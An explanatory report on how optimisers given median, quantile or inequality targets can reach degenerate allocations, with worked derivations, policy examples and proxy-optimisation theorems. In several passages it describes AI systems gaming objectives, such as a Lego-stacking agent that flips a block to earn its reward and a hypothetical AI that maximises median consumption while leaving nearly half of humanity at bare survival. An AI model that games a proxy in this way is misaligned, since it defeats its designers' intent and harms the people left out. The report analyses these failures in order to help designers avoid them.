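# Medians, quantiles and inequality measures as objectives: how an optimiser can meet them with degenerate allocations

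## What is a distributional target, and why would anyone give one to an optimiser?

A distributional target is an objective that depends on how a resource is spread across a population, such as a country's median income, the share of its people above a poverty line, or a measure of how equal their incomes are. Governments and international bodies judge progress by these figures, and some researchers want automated decision systems to pursue them directly. An optimiser is any process that searches the available options for one that scores well on an objective. A capable optimiser can meet a distributional target in ways that its designer would never accept. Median consumption is what the person in the middle of the population consumes, so an AI system told to maximise it can leave just under half of humanity at bare survival and divide everything else among the rest. It may also be able to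 move the median by changing who belongs to the population.

### Allocations and the statistics that score them

An allocation is a list of how much of a resource each person holds. If three people hold 2, 4 and 12 units, the allocation is (2, 4, 12). A person's rank is their position when the list is sorted from smallest holding to largest, so the person with 4 units ranks second. The floor is the lowest holding that physical limits or rules allow for anyone. For consumption, the physical floor is the amount a person needs to stay alive.

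A quantile is the holding below which a given fraction of people fall. The median is the quantile at one half, which is 4 in the example, and the tenth percentile is the quantile at one tenth. For a headcount target, the designer instead fixes a holding as the line and counts the people on one side of it. With the line at 3 units, two of the three people are above it.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality by comparing every person with every other. Haddad, Mahler and colleagues (2024), in *The World Bank’s New Inequality Indicator*, give the formula for N people whose mean holding is x̄:

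G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 N² x̄)

In (2, 4, 12) the mean is 6 and the gaps between people are 2, 8 and 10. The double sum counts each gap twice, so it comes to 40. The denominator is 2 × 9 × 6 = 108, and G is about 0.37. Official publications often multiply G by 100 and call the result the Gini index. The plainest interpretation that Haddad and colleagues offer is that G is the average transfer needed to make two randomly chosen people equal, as a fraction of the mean. G is 0 under perfect equality and (N − 1)/N when one person holds everything, which is two thirds for three people and very nearly 1 for a country. Since a low G means high equality, a designer who wants a score to maximise can use 1 − G.

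A social welfare function ranks allocations by combining everyone's holdings or wellbeing into one number. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, set out the optimiser's problem in three steps. The optimiser considers every allocation that the resource limits permit. A utility function measures how much each person benefits from their share. A welfare function W then combines those utilities into a single score, and the optimiser picks the allocation with the highest score. A simple W adds up the square roots of the holdings, so that an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. A designer can also put a median or an equality score in place of W, and most distributional targets in this subject are choices of that sort.

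### Why designers prefer medians to means

Suppose five people have incomes of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 45. Their mean income is 20 and their median is 15. If the richest person's income rises to 145 and nobody else's changes, the mean doubles to 40 and the median stays at 15. Anyone who looked only at the mean would think the group was twice as well off, though four of its five members had gained nothing. The World Bank's *The Prosperity Gap incorporates a penalty for high inequality* likewise argues that growth in average incomes is a poor sign of development if only a small group benefits.

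*The Median Is the Message* (2014), a working paper on development statistics, proposes adding median household consumption per person, taken from surveys, to the standard development indicators. It rates the median as a far better measure of income-related wellbeing than GDP per capita, and calls it "distribution-aware". The Center for Global Development explains the term by comparing the median with the mean. A few very rich people among many poor ones pull the mean far above the median, and the two draw closer as incomes become less unequal. Strictly, though, the median alone is one person's consumption, and the information about inequality comes from the gap between the median and the mean.

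The median also has a practical advantage over the mean. Most of these figures come from household surveys, and Haddad and colleagues point out that surveys under-represent the top of the distribution because some rich households do not respond and others understate what they have. A billionaire who reports a tenth of the true figure badly distorts the mean but does not change the median.

The median is just as insensitive at the other end, and people who favour it know this. *The Median Versus Inequality-Adjusted GNI as Core Indicator*, a study of living standards in rich countries, recommends giving median income a central place beside GDP per capita. It adds that growth in the median is not a reliable guide to what is happening to the poor, so their incomes need separate monitoring. A statistical office can easily do this by publishing a second series, but an optimiser whose only objective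 is the median has no separate measure of those incomes to take into account.

### Targets now in use

Sustainable Development Goal 10, which UN member states set for 2030, is to reduce inequality. Its first target, in the United Nations' *Reduce inequality within and among countries*, is for the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent in each country to grow faster than the national average. One of the goal's indicators, defined in the United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata*, is the proportion of people living on less than half the national median income. The median comes from the same survey as the count, so the half-median line moves whenever the median does, unlike the fixed line of an ordinary headcount target. The United Nations reports that six in ten of the 109 countries with data have reduced this proportion since 2015, and that about 13 per cent of the world's people still live on less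 than half their country's median income.

In 2024 the World Bank added the number of countries with high inequality to its Corporate Scorecard. The Bank's *Inequality and Shared Prosperity* defines high inequality as a Gini index above 40. Haddad and colleagues counted 52 such countries out of 169, down from 77 at the start of the millennium.

*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, including the Gini index, the wealth share of the richest 1 per cent and a poverty headcount. The group wants governments to build the dashboard into budget approval and cost-benefit analysis, which would bring these statistics closer to being objectives. It also considered a single headline number, household disposable income per person, adjusted upward for countries less unequal than a reference value and downward for countries more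 unequal. Its members did not agree on any headline number.

None of these bodies has a machine maximise its statistic. Operations researchers come closer. Chen and Hooker describe a routing model for food banks whose objective combines the amount of food agencies receive with the Gini coefficient. They also describe a model for siting disaster shelters that combines the Gini with how far each neighbourhood's residents must travel. They would like AI systems in general to work this way. Their main example is mortgage lending, where the allocation is the list of loan amounts a bank approves.

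Chen and Hooker's reasons partly explain why anyone would give an optimiser a distributional objective. A welfare function measures how much each applicant gains or loses, whereas the usual fairness measures only compare groups. To use one, the designer must decide openly how much total benefit to trade for equality. The bank can also use solvers that mathematicians have refined for some eighty years. Finally, Chen and Hooker expect that maximising social welfare will tend to promote equity across all groups, so that nobody has to choose in advance which groups to protect. That expectation is reasonable if the welfare function is a sum of square roots, but quite wrong if it is a median.

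### Proxies and specification gaming

A proxy objective is a measurable objective that someone uses in place of what they want. GDP is the best-known example. Its designers meant it to measure the scale of economic activity, but according to the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, it became a proxy for society's wellbeing over the decades. The median and the Gini are attempts at better proxies. Almost everyone who cares about the middle-ranked person's consumption does so because it usually rises when most people's lives improve.

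Specification gaming is meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from a Lego-stacking task. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the agent, a program that learns by trial and error, for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one was hard, so the agent flipped it upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything. A degenerate optimum is a highest-scoring outcome that the designer would reject.

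Better optimisation can make this worse. Krakovna and colleagues note that a weak algorithm may come closer to what the designer intended because it misses an intricate loophole that a strong one finds. For distributional targets, this makes it less reassuring that the various statistics agree so well in practice. Haddad and colleagues compared the Gini with four other inequality measures across countries and found rank correlations ranging from 0.968, for the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th, to 0.999. They concluded from these high correlations that the choice of measure makes little practical difference when classifying countries as highly unequal.

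But those correlations come from real countries, and an optimiser may evaluate allocations that no country has ever had. For example, in a population of 100, the poorest 9 people could hold nothing, the next 82 could hold 1 unit each and the richest 9 could hold 1,000 each. The 10th and 90th percentiles would both be 1, so their ratio would be 1, as under perfect equality, but the Gini would be 0.90.

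How far an optimiser goes in this direction depends partly on the form of the instruction. The allocation (2, 4, 12) again serves as an example, with 18 units to share out, a floor of zero and the median as the target.

- **Reaching a set level.** Told to get the median to 5, the optimiser can move one unit from the richest person to the middle one, giving (2, 5, 11), or one unit from the poorest, giving (1, 5, 12). Both succeed, and the target supplies no reason to prefer the first. The World Bank's line at a Gini of 40 has this form.
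- **Raising the statistic.** Any increase counts as progress, so both moves qualify, and so does a further step in either direction afterwards. The instruction contains no stopping point.
- **Maximising it.** Only the highest attainable value will do, and that is 9, at (0, 9, 9).

A set level therefore allows a bad allocation but doesn't require one, whereas maximisation may require one. Most official targets are of the milder kinds, but Chen and Hooker's optimisation problem is of the third kind.

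### Two tests for a target

Welfare economists have long had ways to check whether a score responds sensibly to changes in an allocation. This report mainly uses two of them.

Monotonicity requires the score to rise whenever one person gains and nobody loses. If the richest of the three people gains 3 units, so that (2, 4, 12) becomes (2, 4, 15), a monotonic score goes up.

The transfer principle, named after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, requires the score to rise when a richer person gives to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. For example, the score must rise if the richest person gives 1 unit to the poorest, changing (2, 4, 12) to (3, 4, 11).

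| Score | Start: (2, 4, 12) | Richest gains 3: (2, 4, 15) | Richest gives 1 to poorest: (3, 4, 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equality score, 1 − G | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Sum of square roots | 6.88 | 7.29 | 7.05 |

The sum of square roots passes both tests. The mean passes the first but fails the second, because it depends only on the total. The equality score passes the second, since it rises after the transfer, but fails the first because it drops when the richest person gains, even though nobody is worse off.

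The median fails both, and it can move in the opposite direction to the one the transfer principle requires. If the middle person in (2, 4, 12) gives 1 unit to the poorest, the allocation becomes (3, 3, 12) and the median falls from 4 to 3. The reverse transfer produces (1, 5, 12) and raises the median to 5.

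## Which allocation makes a median or quantile as high as possible?

If an optimiser has a fixed total to share out and can give any amount to anyone, it maximises a median or any other quantile by leaving everyone ranked below that quantile at the floor and dividing the rest equally among everyone else. If its options are narrower, the best allocation changes, sometimes enough to make the target harmless.

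### The best allocation for each rank

Suppose n people share a total of R units, nobody can hold less than b, and the target is the k-th smallest holding, m. The k − 1 people ranked below hold at least b each. The other n − k + 1 people, including the k-th person, hold at least m each. Together these minimum amounts cannot exceed the total:

(k − 1)b + (n − k + 1)m ≤ R

Rearranging gives the highest value that m can take:

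m ≤ (R − (k − 1)b) / (n − k + 1)

To reach this limit, the optimiser must give everyone exactly the minimum for their group, which is b for people below rank k and m for everyone else. It can choose only who goes in each group.

For example, let five people share 100 units, with a floor of zero.

| Target | Best allocation | Value reached |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest holding | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 |
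| Second smallest | 0, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 |
| Median | 0, 0, 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Fourth smallest | 0, 0, 0, 50, 50 | 50 |
| Largest holding | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 100 |

Only the first target gives everyone a share. Each time the target moves up one rank, the optimiser gives nothing to one more person and divides that person's share among those who remain. Raising the floor gives the people left out more but does not reduce their number. With a floor of 5, for instance, the best allocation for the median is (5, 5, 30, 30, 30).

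### Why a median cannot exceed twice the mean

Markov's inequality gives the same limit in terms of the mean. If no holding is negative, the fraction of people who hold at least an amount a is at most the mean divided by a, because otherwise those people would together hold more than the total. At least half of any population holds the median or more, so the median is at most twice the mean.

In the five-person example, three of the five people hold at least the median, so the limit is 20 ÷ (3/5), or about 33.3. With 101 people, the limit is about 1.98 times the mean, and it approaches twice the mean as the population grows.

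Markov's inequality becomes an equality only if everyone holds either nothing or exactly a. So the median reaches its limit only under the degenerate allocation.

The same reasoning works for any quantile τ. A fraction 1 − τ of the population holds at least that much, so in a large population the quantile can reach at most

mean / (1 − τ)

or (mean − τb) / (1 − τ) with a floor of b. The tenth percentile can reach 1.11 times the mean if a tenth of the people have nothing. The ninetieth percentile can reach ten times the mean if nine tenths have nothing.

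Some economists propose quantiles as objectives. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, consider a planner who judges health policies by a quantile of people's welfare instead of the mean. They point out that researchers already do something similar when they compare treatments in clinical trials by median survival time. One attraction is that the planner only needs to know which outcomes are better, not by how much. Social choice theorists call essentially the same rule positional dictatorship, because the outcome for the person at one rank settles the choice for everybody.

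Manski and Mullahy describe a planner as more averse to inequality if the planner chooses a lower quantile, with the smallest holding as the limiting case. The derivation partly supports this, since maximising a lower quantile puts fewer people at the floor and raises the quantile less by doing so. But the planner leaves nobody at the floor only when maximising the smallest holding. In a country of 50 million people, the best allocation for the tenth percentile reduces about 5 million people to the floor and raises everyone else only 11 per cent above an equal share.

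### Starting from an ordinary allocation

An optimiser usually starts from people's existing holdings. Suppose the five people hold 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 units, so the median is 20. To raise the median to 21, the optimiser has to give the middle person one unit, which it can take from any of the other four.

| Median reached | Taking from the richer two where possible | Taking from the poorer two |
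|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10, 15, 21, 25, 29 | 9, 15, 21, 25, 30 |
| 25 | 10, 15, 25, 25, 25 | 5, 15, 25, 25, 30 |
| 30 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 30 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 30 |
| 33.3 | 0, 0, 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0, 0, 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |

The two allocations in each row have the same median, so the choice between them depends on how easy it is to take from each person. If cutting a benefit is simpler than collecting a wealth tax, the optimiser will cut the benefit.

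To raise the median above 25, the optimiser has to take from the poorer two people. The top three, including the median person, hold 75 units between them, so redistribution among them can bring each to 25 at most. In general, an optimiser can raise a quantile without taking from anyone below it until the quantile equals the average holding of the people at that rank and above. Each further unit on the median requires one more unit for each of the top three, and all three units have to come from the poorer two. Those two hold 25 units, so taking everything they have raises the median to 33.3.

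A median target is safer to pursue when incomes are unequal than when they are equal. With incomes of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 45, the top three average 26, so redistribution could raise the median from 15 to 26 by taking only from the richest person. If all five people have 20, any redistribution that raises the median makes somebody poorer than they were and poorer than the rest.

The same calculation shows which target medians are safe. In the example, the optimiser can reach a median of 24 without taking anything from the poorer two, but to reach 30 it must take 15 of their combined 25 units.

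When the target median is below the maximum, a tie-breaking rule could steer the optimiser away from taking from the poor. Manski and Mullahy describe a rule, first proposed by Manski for individual decisions, that compares options by one quantile and moves on to a second only if the first is equal. Suppose a designer asks for a median of exactly 25 and uses the smallest holding to break ties. The rule would then rank (10, 15, 25, 25, 25) above (5, 15, 25, 25, 30), and (12.5, 12.5, 25, 25, 25) above both. But if the instruction is to maximise the median, the rule has no effect, because only one allocation reaches 33.3, apart from the choice of who gets which share.

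Limiting the overall spread of holdings has more effect. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the highest value that a quantile can reach when the mean and the standard deviation σ are both fixed:

mean + σ√(τ / (1 − τ))

If the mean and standard deviation are fixed, the median of a large population can be at most one standard deviation above the mean. The best allocation again has only two groups, but they are closer together. In the five-person example, σ is about 7.1. An optimiser that had to keep σ at that value would choose roughly (11.3, 11.3, 25.8, 25.8, 25.8), which corresponds to τ = 2/5 because two of the five people are in the lower group. The poorest person is slightly better off than before, while the next poorest loses almost 4 units.

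### When the total can change

So far the total has been fixed at 100. If the optimiser can increase the total, a median target gives it a reason to do so, because every 3 extra units raise the highest possible median by 1. But the top three people receive all of the increase, so the other two stay at the floor.

If transfers waste resources, the optimiser cannot raise the median as far, but it still takes everything from the people below the median. If the starting allocation is again (10, 15, 20, 25, 30) and half of whatever the optimiser takes is lost, the allocation with the highest median is (0, 0, 29, 29, 29), with a total of 87. If nine tenths is lost, it is (0, 0, 23.3, 23.3, 23.3). The optimiser takes all 25 units from the poorer two and another 8.3 from the richer two, and only 3.3 units reach the person in the middle. The median rises from 20 to 23.3 while the mean falls from 20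 to 14. The poorer two's losses do not affect the median, so taking from them raises it as long as some of what is taken reaches the person in the middle.

The result changes if people stop producing when they lose what they have. Suppose the poorer two together produce the 25 units they hold, and stop working once the optimiser takes them. The total falls to 75, and the other three get 25 each, which they could have had by sharing their own 75 units equally. The optimiser would get a higher median by keeping the poorer two at work and taking what they produce.

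Brett and Weymark (2017), in *Voting over selfishly optimal nonlinear income tax schedules*, study a version of this problem in which people choose how much to work. They ask which income tax a person of a given skill would impose if allowed to choose it alone. The government sees incomes but not skills, and it can spend only what it collects. In this model, more skilled people always end up at least as well off as less skilled people, so the tax that is best for the person of median skill also maximises median wellbeing.

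That tax takes from people on both sides of the median. People well above it face the same marginal rates as under a tax designed to help the worst-off, and those rates are positive for everyone except the most skilled person. Marginal rates are negative for people well below the median, so they receive a subsidy on each extra unit they earn. This induces them to work more, while the schedule as a whole transfers as much as possible from them to the middle. People near the median all earn the same income before tax.

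When a dictator sets income taxes selfishly, the least skilled could end up working for little or no reward, so Brett and Weymark (2016), in *Voting over Selfishly Optimal Nonlinear Income Tax Schedules with a Minimum-Utility Constraint*, add a floor on wellbeing. They find that higher-ranked dictators gain more from lowering the floor, because they have more people below them to take from and fewer above. If the floor restrains only some dictators, the unrestrained ones are those with the lowest skills.

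This is milder than the result for a fixed total, where an optimiser pushes people down to the floor for every target except the smallest holding. In the tax model, workers can respond to a harsh schedule by earning less, and the government cannot tell a low-skilled worker from a skilled one who is choosing to work less. If the target quantile is low enough, these constraints may be enough to protect the people below it.

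Brett and Weymark also show that the median person's preferred tax would beat any other person's preferred tax in a majority vote. If real elections worked like this, democracies would already be maximising the median. The economist Aaron Director believed that redistribution runs from both the poor and the rich to the middle classes. *Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution* (Stigler, 1970) uses a similar argument to explain this pattern.

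The evidence for the pattern is mixed. *The Effect of Inequality on Redistribution*, by Boskin and Elnahal, finds that redistribution in the United States offsets changes in market incomes most strongly for the middle fifth, and calls the beneficiary the "greedy median voter". But Elkjaer and Iversen (2022) found that redistribution in 17 advanced democracies between 1980 and 2019 compensated the middle class for rising inequality and, to a perhaps surprising degree, the poor as well. The United States was a large outlier. *Still a Director's Law?*, a survey of this research, adds that the median-voter model describes modern democracies only under strong and unrealistic assumptions. Elected governments therefore seem to maximise the median only weakly, if at all, and their record is weak evidence of what an optimiser would do with no other objective and no voters to face.

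### What the optimiser is able to do

A median target is harmless if the optimiser can only raise everyone's productivity by the same percentage. For example, a rise of 10 per cent turns (10, 15, 20, 25, 30) into (11, 16.5, 22, 27.5, 33), which raises the mean and every quantile. The target is also harmless when the percentages differ, as long as one of any two available options leaves nobody worse off than the other does. The median may be the same under both options, but it is never higher under the worse one.

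Now suppose the optimiser cannot take from anyone but can decide who receives 10 newly produced units. It will choose (10, 15, 27.5, 27.5, 30). The poorest two get none of the growth, however long it continues.

In many medical problems, an optimiser chooses actions for people but cannot move benefits between them. In *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Lei and Qu (2026) simulate patients who go through two stages of care, with two options at each. For the third of patients with the highest severity scores, one second-stage option usually helps but carries a one-in-five chance of a serious setback. The rule with the best mean outcome chooses that option for all of these patients, while the rule with the best median outcome avoids it for some of them.

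Compared with the mean-maximising rule, the median-maximising rule raised the median outcome from 2.296 to 2.332 and the tenth percentile from −0.327 to −0.251, but slightly lowered the mean. Worsening one patient's outcome could not improve another's, so sacrificing anybody would not have helped. The benefit to the worst-off patients was still a side effect, and a rule aimed directly at the tenth percentile raised it to 0.126. Lei and Qu built this scenario to make the rules differ, so it shows that a median target can be benign, but not how often.

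*Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2021) shows that, even here, if one group of patients starts to respond better to treatment, the median-maximising treatment for another group can change, although that second group has not. This happens because the rule assigns each patient the treatment most likely to put them above the population median, and the first group's improvement has moved that median. A doctor would find it hard to justify such a change to the patient.

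A policy with very few settings also leaves an optimiser little room to raise a quantile at the expense of people below it. Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, object to quantile objectives because they overlook everyone below the quantile, but the tenth-percentile objective performs respectably in their simulation of a million people. The policymaker sets a single cutoff, and everyone whose score on some characteristic is at or below it receives the treatment. This leaves little scope to help the person at the tenth percentile while abandoning those just below. Fan and colleagues found the best cutoff for each of four objectives: the mean, a welfare function based on the Gini, the tenth percentile, and the average outcome of the worst-off tenth. The cutoff for the tenth percentile produced a narrower spread of outcomes than those for the mean or the Gini-based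 function, and came closest to the one for the average of the worst-off tenth.

Wireless networks are much closer to the five-person example, because a transmitter has limited power that can be divided among users in any proportion. Engineers often judge these networks by the fifth-percentile data rate, which reflects service at the edge of a cell. *Percentile Optimization in Wireless Networks* (Khan and Adve, 2024) reports that industry standards for future networks call for three times the fifth-percentile rate of current 5G. With 100 users, that is the fifth-lowest rate. An optimiser told to maximise it could switch off four users and give their power to the other 96. It would pick the four with the worst reception, because they need the most power for a given rate, but they are the people the target was meant to help. Khan and Adve instead maximise the sum of the lowest rates up to the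 chosen percentile, which includes the rates of those four users.

A government can choose spending programmes, which are fairly blunt, and set taxes, which it can adjust finely to each level of income. *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that a government that controls both should pick the programmes with the greatest total benefit and redistribute only through taxes. The proof assumes that a programme's total benefit does not depend on how incomes are distributed, and that each person's share of it depends on their income. The result holds whichever social welfare function the government uses, so it also applies to a median.

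Under those assumptions, an optimiser with a median target and control of both instruments would choose the same programmes as a planner who cared about everyone, and would use only the tax schedule to take resources away from people, so an auditor who examined only the programmes would find nothing wrong. If the optimiser controlled only the programmes, it would favour those that benefited the middle, even if they reduced the total, but it could take from the poor only as much as the available programmes allowed.

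## Why do these statistics leave so many people unprotected?

A quantile leaves people unprotected because it gives all its weight to one rank. A rank weight is how much a score rises when the person at a given rank, counting from the poorest, gains one unit. For five people with different holdings, the weights under four scores are:

| Score | Poorest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
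| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean × (1 − G) | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Smallest holding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An optimiser with a fixed total to allocate raises a score by moving units from ranks with low weights to ranks with high weights. If the score is the mean, no transfer changes it. If the score is the mean multiplied by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one raises it, and the optimiser ends at equal shares. If the score is the median, the optimiser can take from anyone except the middle person without lowering it.

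An optimiser that keeps the median fixed can take from people above it only until they are level with the middle person, but it can take everything that people below it hold above the floor.

### Resistance to outliers

Statisticians value the median for this insensitivity. One measure of it is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data someone would have to corrupt to push a statistic beyond any limit. One false value can do that to a mean. It takes about half the data to do it to the median, and a fraction τ or 1 − τ, whichever is smaller, to do it to the τ-quantile.

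Suppose a survey covers 101 people and the 50 lowest answers are all wrong. The median is still correct as long as the true values are below the middle answer, which makes it very useful when data contain errors. But the median also stays the same if the answers are accurate and an optimiser then takes everything from those 50 people, so an official who monitors only the median will not notice.

The share of false low readings that a quantile can withstand equals the share of people an optimiser can leave with nothing without lowering it. For the fifth percentile, that share is about 5%. If the objective is the smallest holding, the optimiser can't neglect anyone, but a single false zero reduces the measure to zero. A designer who chooses a quantile because it resists bad data at the bottom therefore accepts less protection for the people there.

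The influence function gives a finer measure. It describes how far a statistic moves, per unit of added data, when someone adds a few observations at a value x. For the mean it is x minus the mean, which has no limit. For a quantile q it takes only two values:

(τ − 1) / f(q) if x is below q, and τ / f(q) if x is above q

Here f(q) is the density of people at the quantile. Someone with barely enough to survive and someone one penny below the median therefore have the same effect on the median.

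Robustness to bad data is a good reason to report a median, but it gives people no protection once the median is the objective. Survey errors arise for reasons unrelated to the median, whereas an optimiser searches for changes that raise its score and can make them by taking from anyone whose losses don't lower it.

### The case for letting one rank decide

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences or wellbeing into a collective ranking, provides an argument for quantile rules. It begins with a doubt about measurement. Perhaps an observer can tell that one person is better off than another, but not by how much. Economists worked out the consequences around 1980, in papers that include Gevers's *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings* (1979) and Roberts's *Possibility Theorems with Interpersonally Comparable Welfare Levels* (1980). A survey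 by Blackorby and Bossert (2004), *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, states the main result for rules that rank outcomes only by the list of people's wellbeing levels. It has four assumptions:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which level.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, it is the better outcome.
- Continuity: small changes in wellbeing do not cause jumps in the ranking.
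- Ordinal full comparability: only comparisons of levels count, so the ranking stays the same if the same increasing function rescales everyone's wellbeing.

The only rules that satisfy all four are positional dictatorships, in which one rank decides.

The last assumption excludes any rule that adds up wellbeing, as an example with two people shows. In one outcome both have a wellbeing of 16, and in the other they have 1 and 36. The second outcome has the larger sum, 37 to 32. If every number is replaced by its square root, the outcomes become (4, 4) and (1, 6), and the first has the larger sum, 8 to 7. Ranking outcomes by their smallest level puts the first ahead on both scales, and ranking them by their largest level puts the second ahead on both, so either of those rules satisfies the assumption.

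Roughly speaking, only one rank can matter because the rule's result must stay the same when parts of the scale are stretched. If two ranks mattered, some gain at one would exactly offset some loss at the other. Stretching the part of the scale where the gain occurs would enlarge the gain and upset that balance.

Without any comparisons of welfare between people, weak Pareto and continuity lead to a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, in which one named person decides everything. If welfare levels can be compared and anonymity is required, whoever holds a particular rank decides instead.

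This makes a quantile rule look principled. A planner like Manski and Mullahy's, who knows only which outcomes are better than others, has no other option under the remaining assumptions. But the theorem doesn't determine which rank to use. A rule based only on the best-off person's outcome satisfies all four assumptions, as does the median.

Weak Pareto is also easy to satisfy, since it applies only when everybody gains. Strong Pareto is monotonicity applied to wellbeing, and Blackorby and Bossert note that every positional dictatorship violates it. These rules also violate the condition that people unaffected by a change should not determine whether it is good. Suppose two people move from 1 and 5 to 3 and 4. The median rises from 2 to 3 if a third person has 2 throughout, but falls from 5 to 4 if the third person has 6 throughout.

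A designer who wants strong Pareto and anonymity has to give up either continuity or the restriction to comparing levels of wellbeing. Without continuity, one candidate is leximin, which compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off if those are tied, and so on. Everyone counts under leximin, but the smallest loss to the worst-off person outweighs any gain to everybody else. Blackorby and Bossert's conditions lead to adding up wellbeing if the rule can also use differences in wellbeing, and to a family of sums of powers if it can use ratios. For positive numbers, that family includes the sum of square roots.

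The restriction to levels is the better one to drop, particularly when the target is a resource. An optimiser already adds and subtracts units of food or money to stay within its total, so cubing everyone's consumption does more than relabel it. The restriction is more plausible for wellbeing, which has no obvious unit. Even there, the restriction prevents a rule from treating the loss of a day's pay differently from the loss of everything when both leave the ranks unchanged. Few people who care about the poor would accept that. Someone still has to decide how quickly the value of an extra unit declines, which measurement alone cannot settle.

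### What happens to whatever an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same problem from the optimiser's side. It represents the world by L attributes, each with a lower bound. Raising any attribute raises the cost of a state, and a state is feasible if its cost is within a limit. A human's utility rises with every attribute, but the human can only give a robot a proxy that includes J of them, where J is less than L. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

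They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. If an unmentioned attribute were above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed budget on a mentioned attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

In one model, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Its designers put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes.

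Each attribute might also represent a different person's wellbeing, as Neth mentions in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of this model. If a government's objective included only the incomes of registered households, Theorem 1 would predict that unregistered households end up at the floor.

A median fits the model less neatly. Anyone's holding can affect the median by crossing the middle, so no one is permanently absent from it. The theorem also requires a proxy to rise whenever one person gains, which the median does not always do. In the allocation (0, 0, 33.3, 33.3, 33.3), giving one more unit to one of the top three leaves the median unchanged. The proof still works if the optimiser divides whatever it takes from a person below the median among everyone at the median and above.

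The connection is clearer when the k-th smallest of n holdings is written in another way:

k-th smallest holding = the largest value, over all groups of n − k + 1 people, of the smallest holding in the group

An optimiser therefore maximises a quantile by picking a group of the required size and making its worst-off member as well off as possible. The welfare of everyone outside the group can fall without lowering the quantile, just as an attribute left out of an objective can change without affecting it. With five people and a median target, there are ten possible groups of three.

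In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's original model, a human decides which attributes to include in the objective, and some of their remedies depend on choosing them well. A quantile is worse for the designer in this respect, because the designer fixes only how many people to leave out. The optimiser chooses which people, as it would choose the four wireless users with the worst reception.

### How large the loss can be

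Theorem 1 does not prove that the final state is bad. A designer who cared only about total income, for instance, would not object to half the population having none.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level u, the states that are within the resource limit and have utility of at least u must form a compact set, ignoring the lower bounds. Compact here means that the set includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction, so continued change in one direction eventually leads to states that exceed the resource limit or have utility below u. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility down to u or lower, for any u, provided that an attribute the proxy leaves out has a low enough lower bound. If the condition fails, the theorem does not guarantee this.

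Two welfare functions illustrate the difference when people share a fixed total. Under the first, a plain sum, moving 1,000 from one person to another leaves welfare unchanged, and so does any larger transfer. The set is therefore unbounded, and the condition fails. Under the second, a person who holds x contributes −e^(−x) to welfare. Nobody's contribution can exceed zero, but a person with a holding of −5 contributes about −148. Because other people's gains are limited, they cannot offset a loss that keeps growing, so the condition holds.

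Negative holdings are debts. If an optimiser can put people into unlimited debt, it can raise the median without limit by taking ever more from the people below it, and under the second welfare function the harm is also unlimited. For consumption, the lower bound cannot fall below bare survival, and in that case Theorem 2 does not guarantee that any harm occurs.

Neth objects to the condition partly for this reason. In his example the attributes are happiness x and beauty y, both nonnegative, utility is x + y, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Starting from (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but starting from (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why utility falls in only one of them.

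Neth also argues that the condition excludes too much. It fails for every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do harm even when things can only get so bad. He instead proposes Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start and that every feasible state that minimises it is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy leaves things worse than doing nothing.

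The objection is a sound warning about how to read Theorem 2, but it does not refute the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves state the requirement about low bounds, and a loss cannot be unlimited if utility has a lower limit. Neth's question is more useful for distributional targets, because people can suffer badly without suffering infinitely. In his answer, though, he assumes that a feature ending at its minimum is worse than the status quo. Since Theorem 1 already establishes that the feature ends there, this assumption leaves little to prove.

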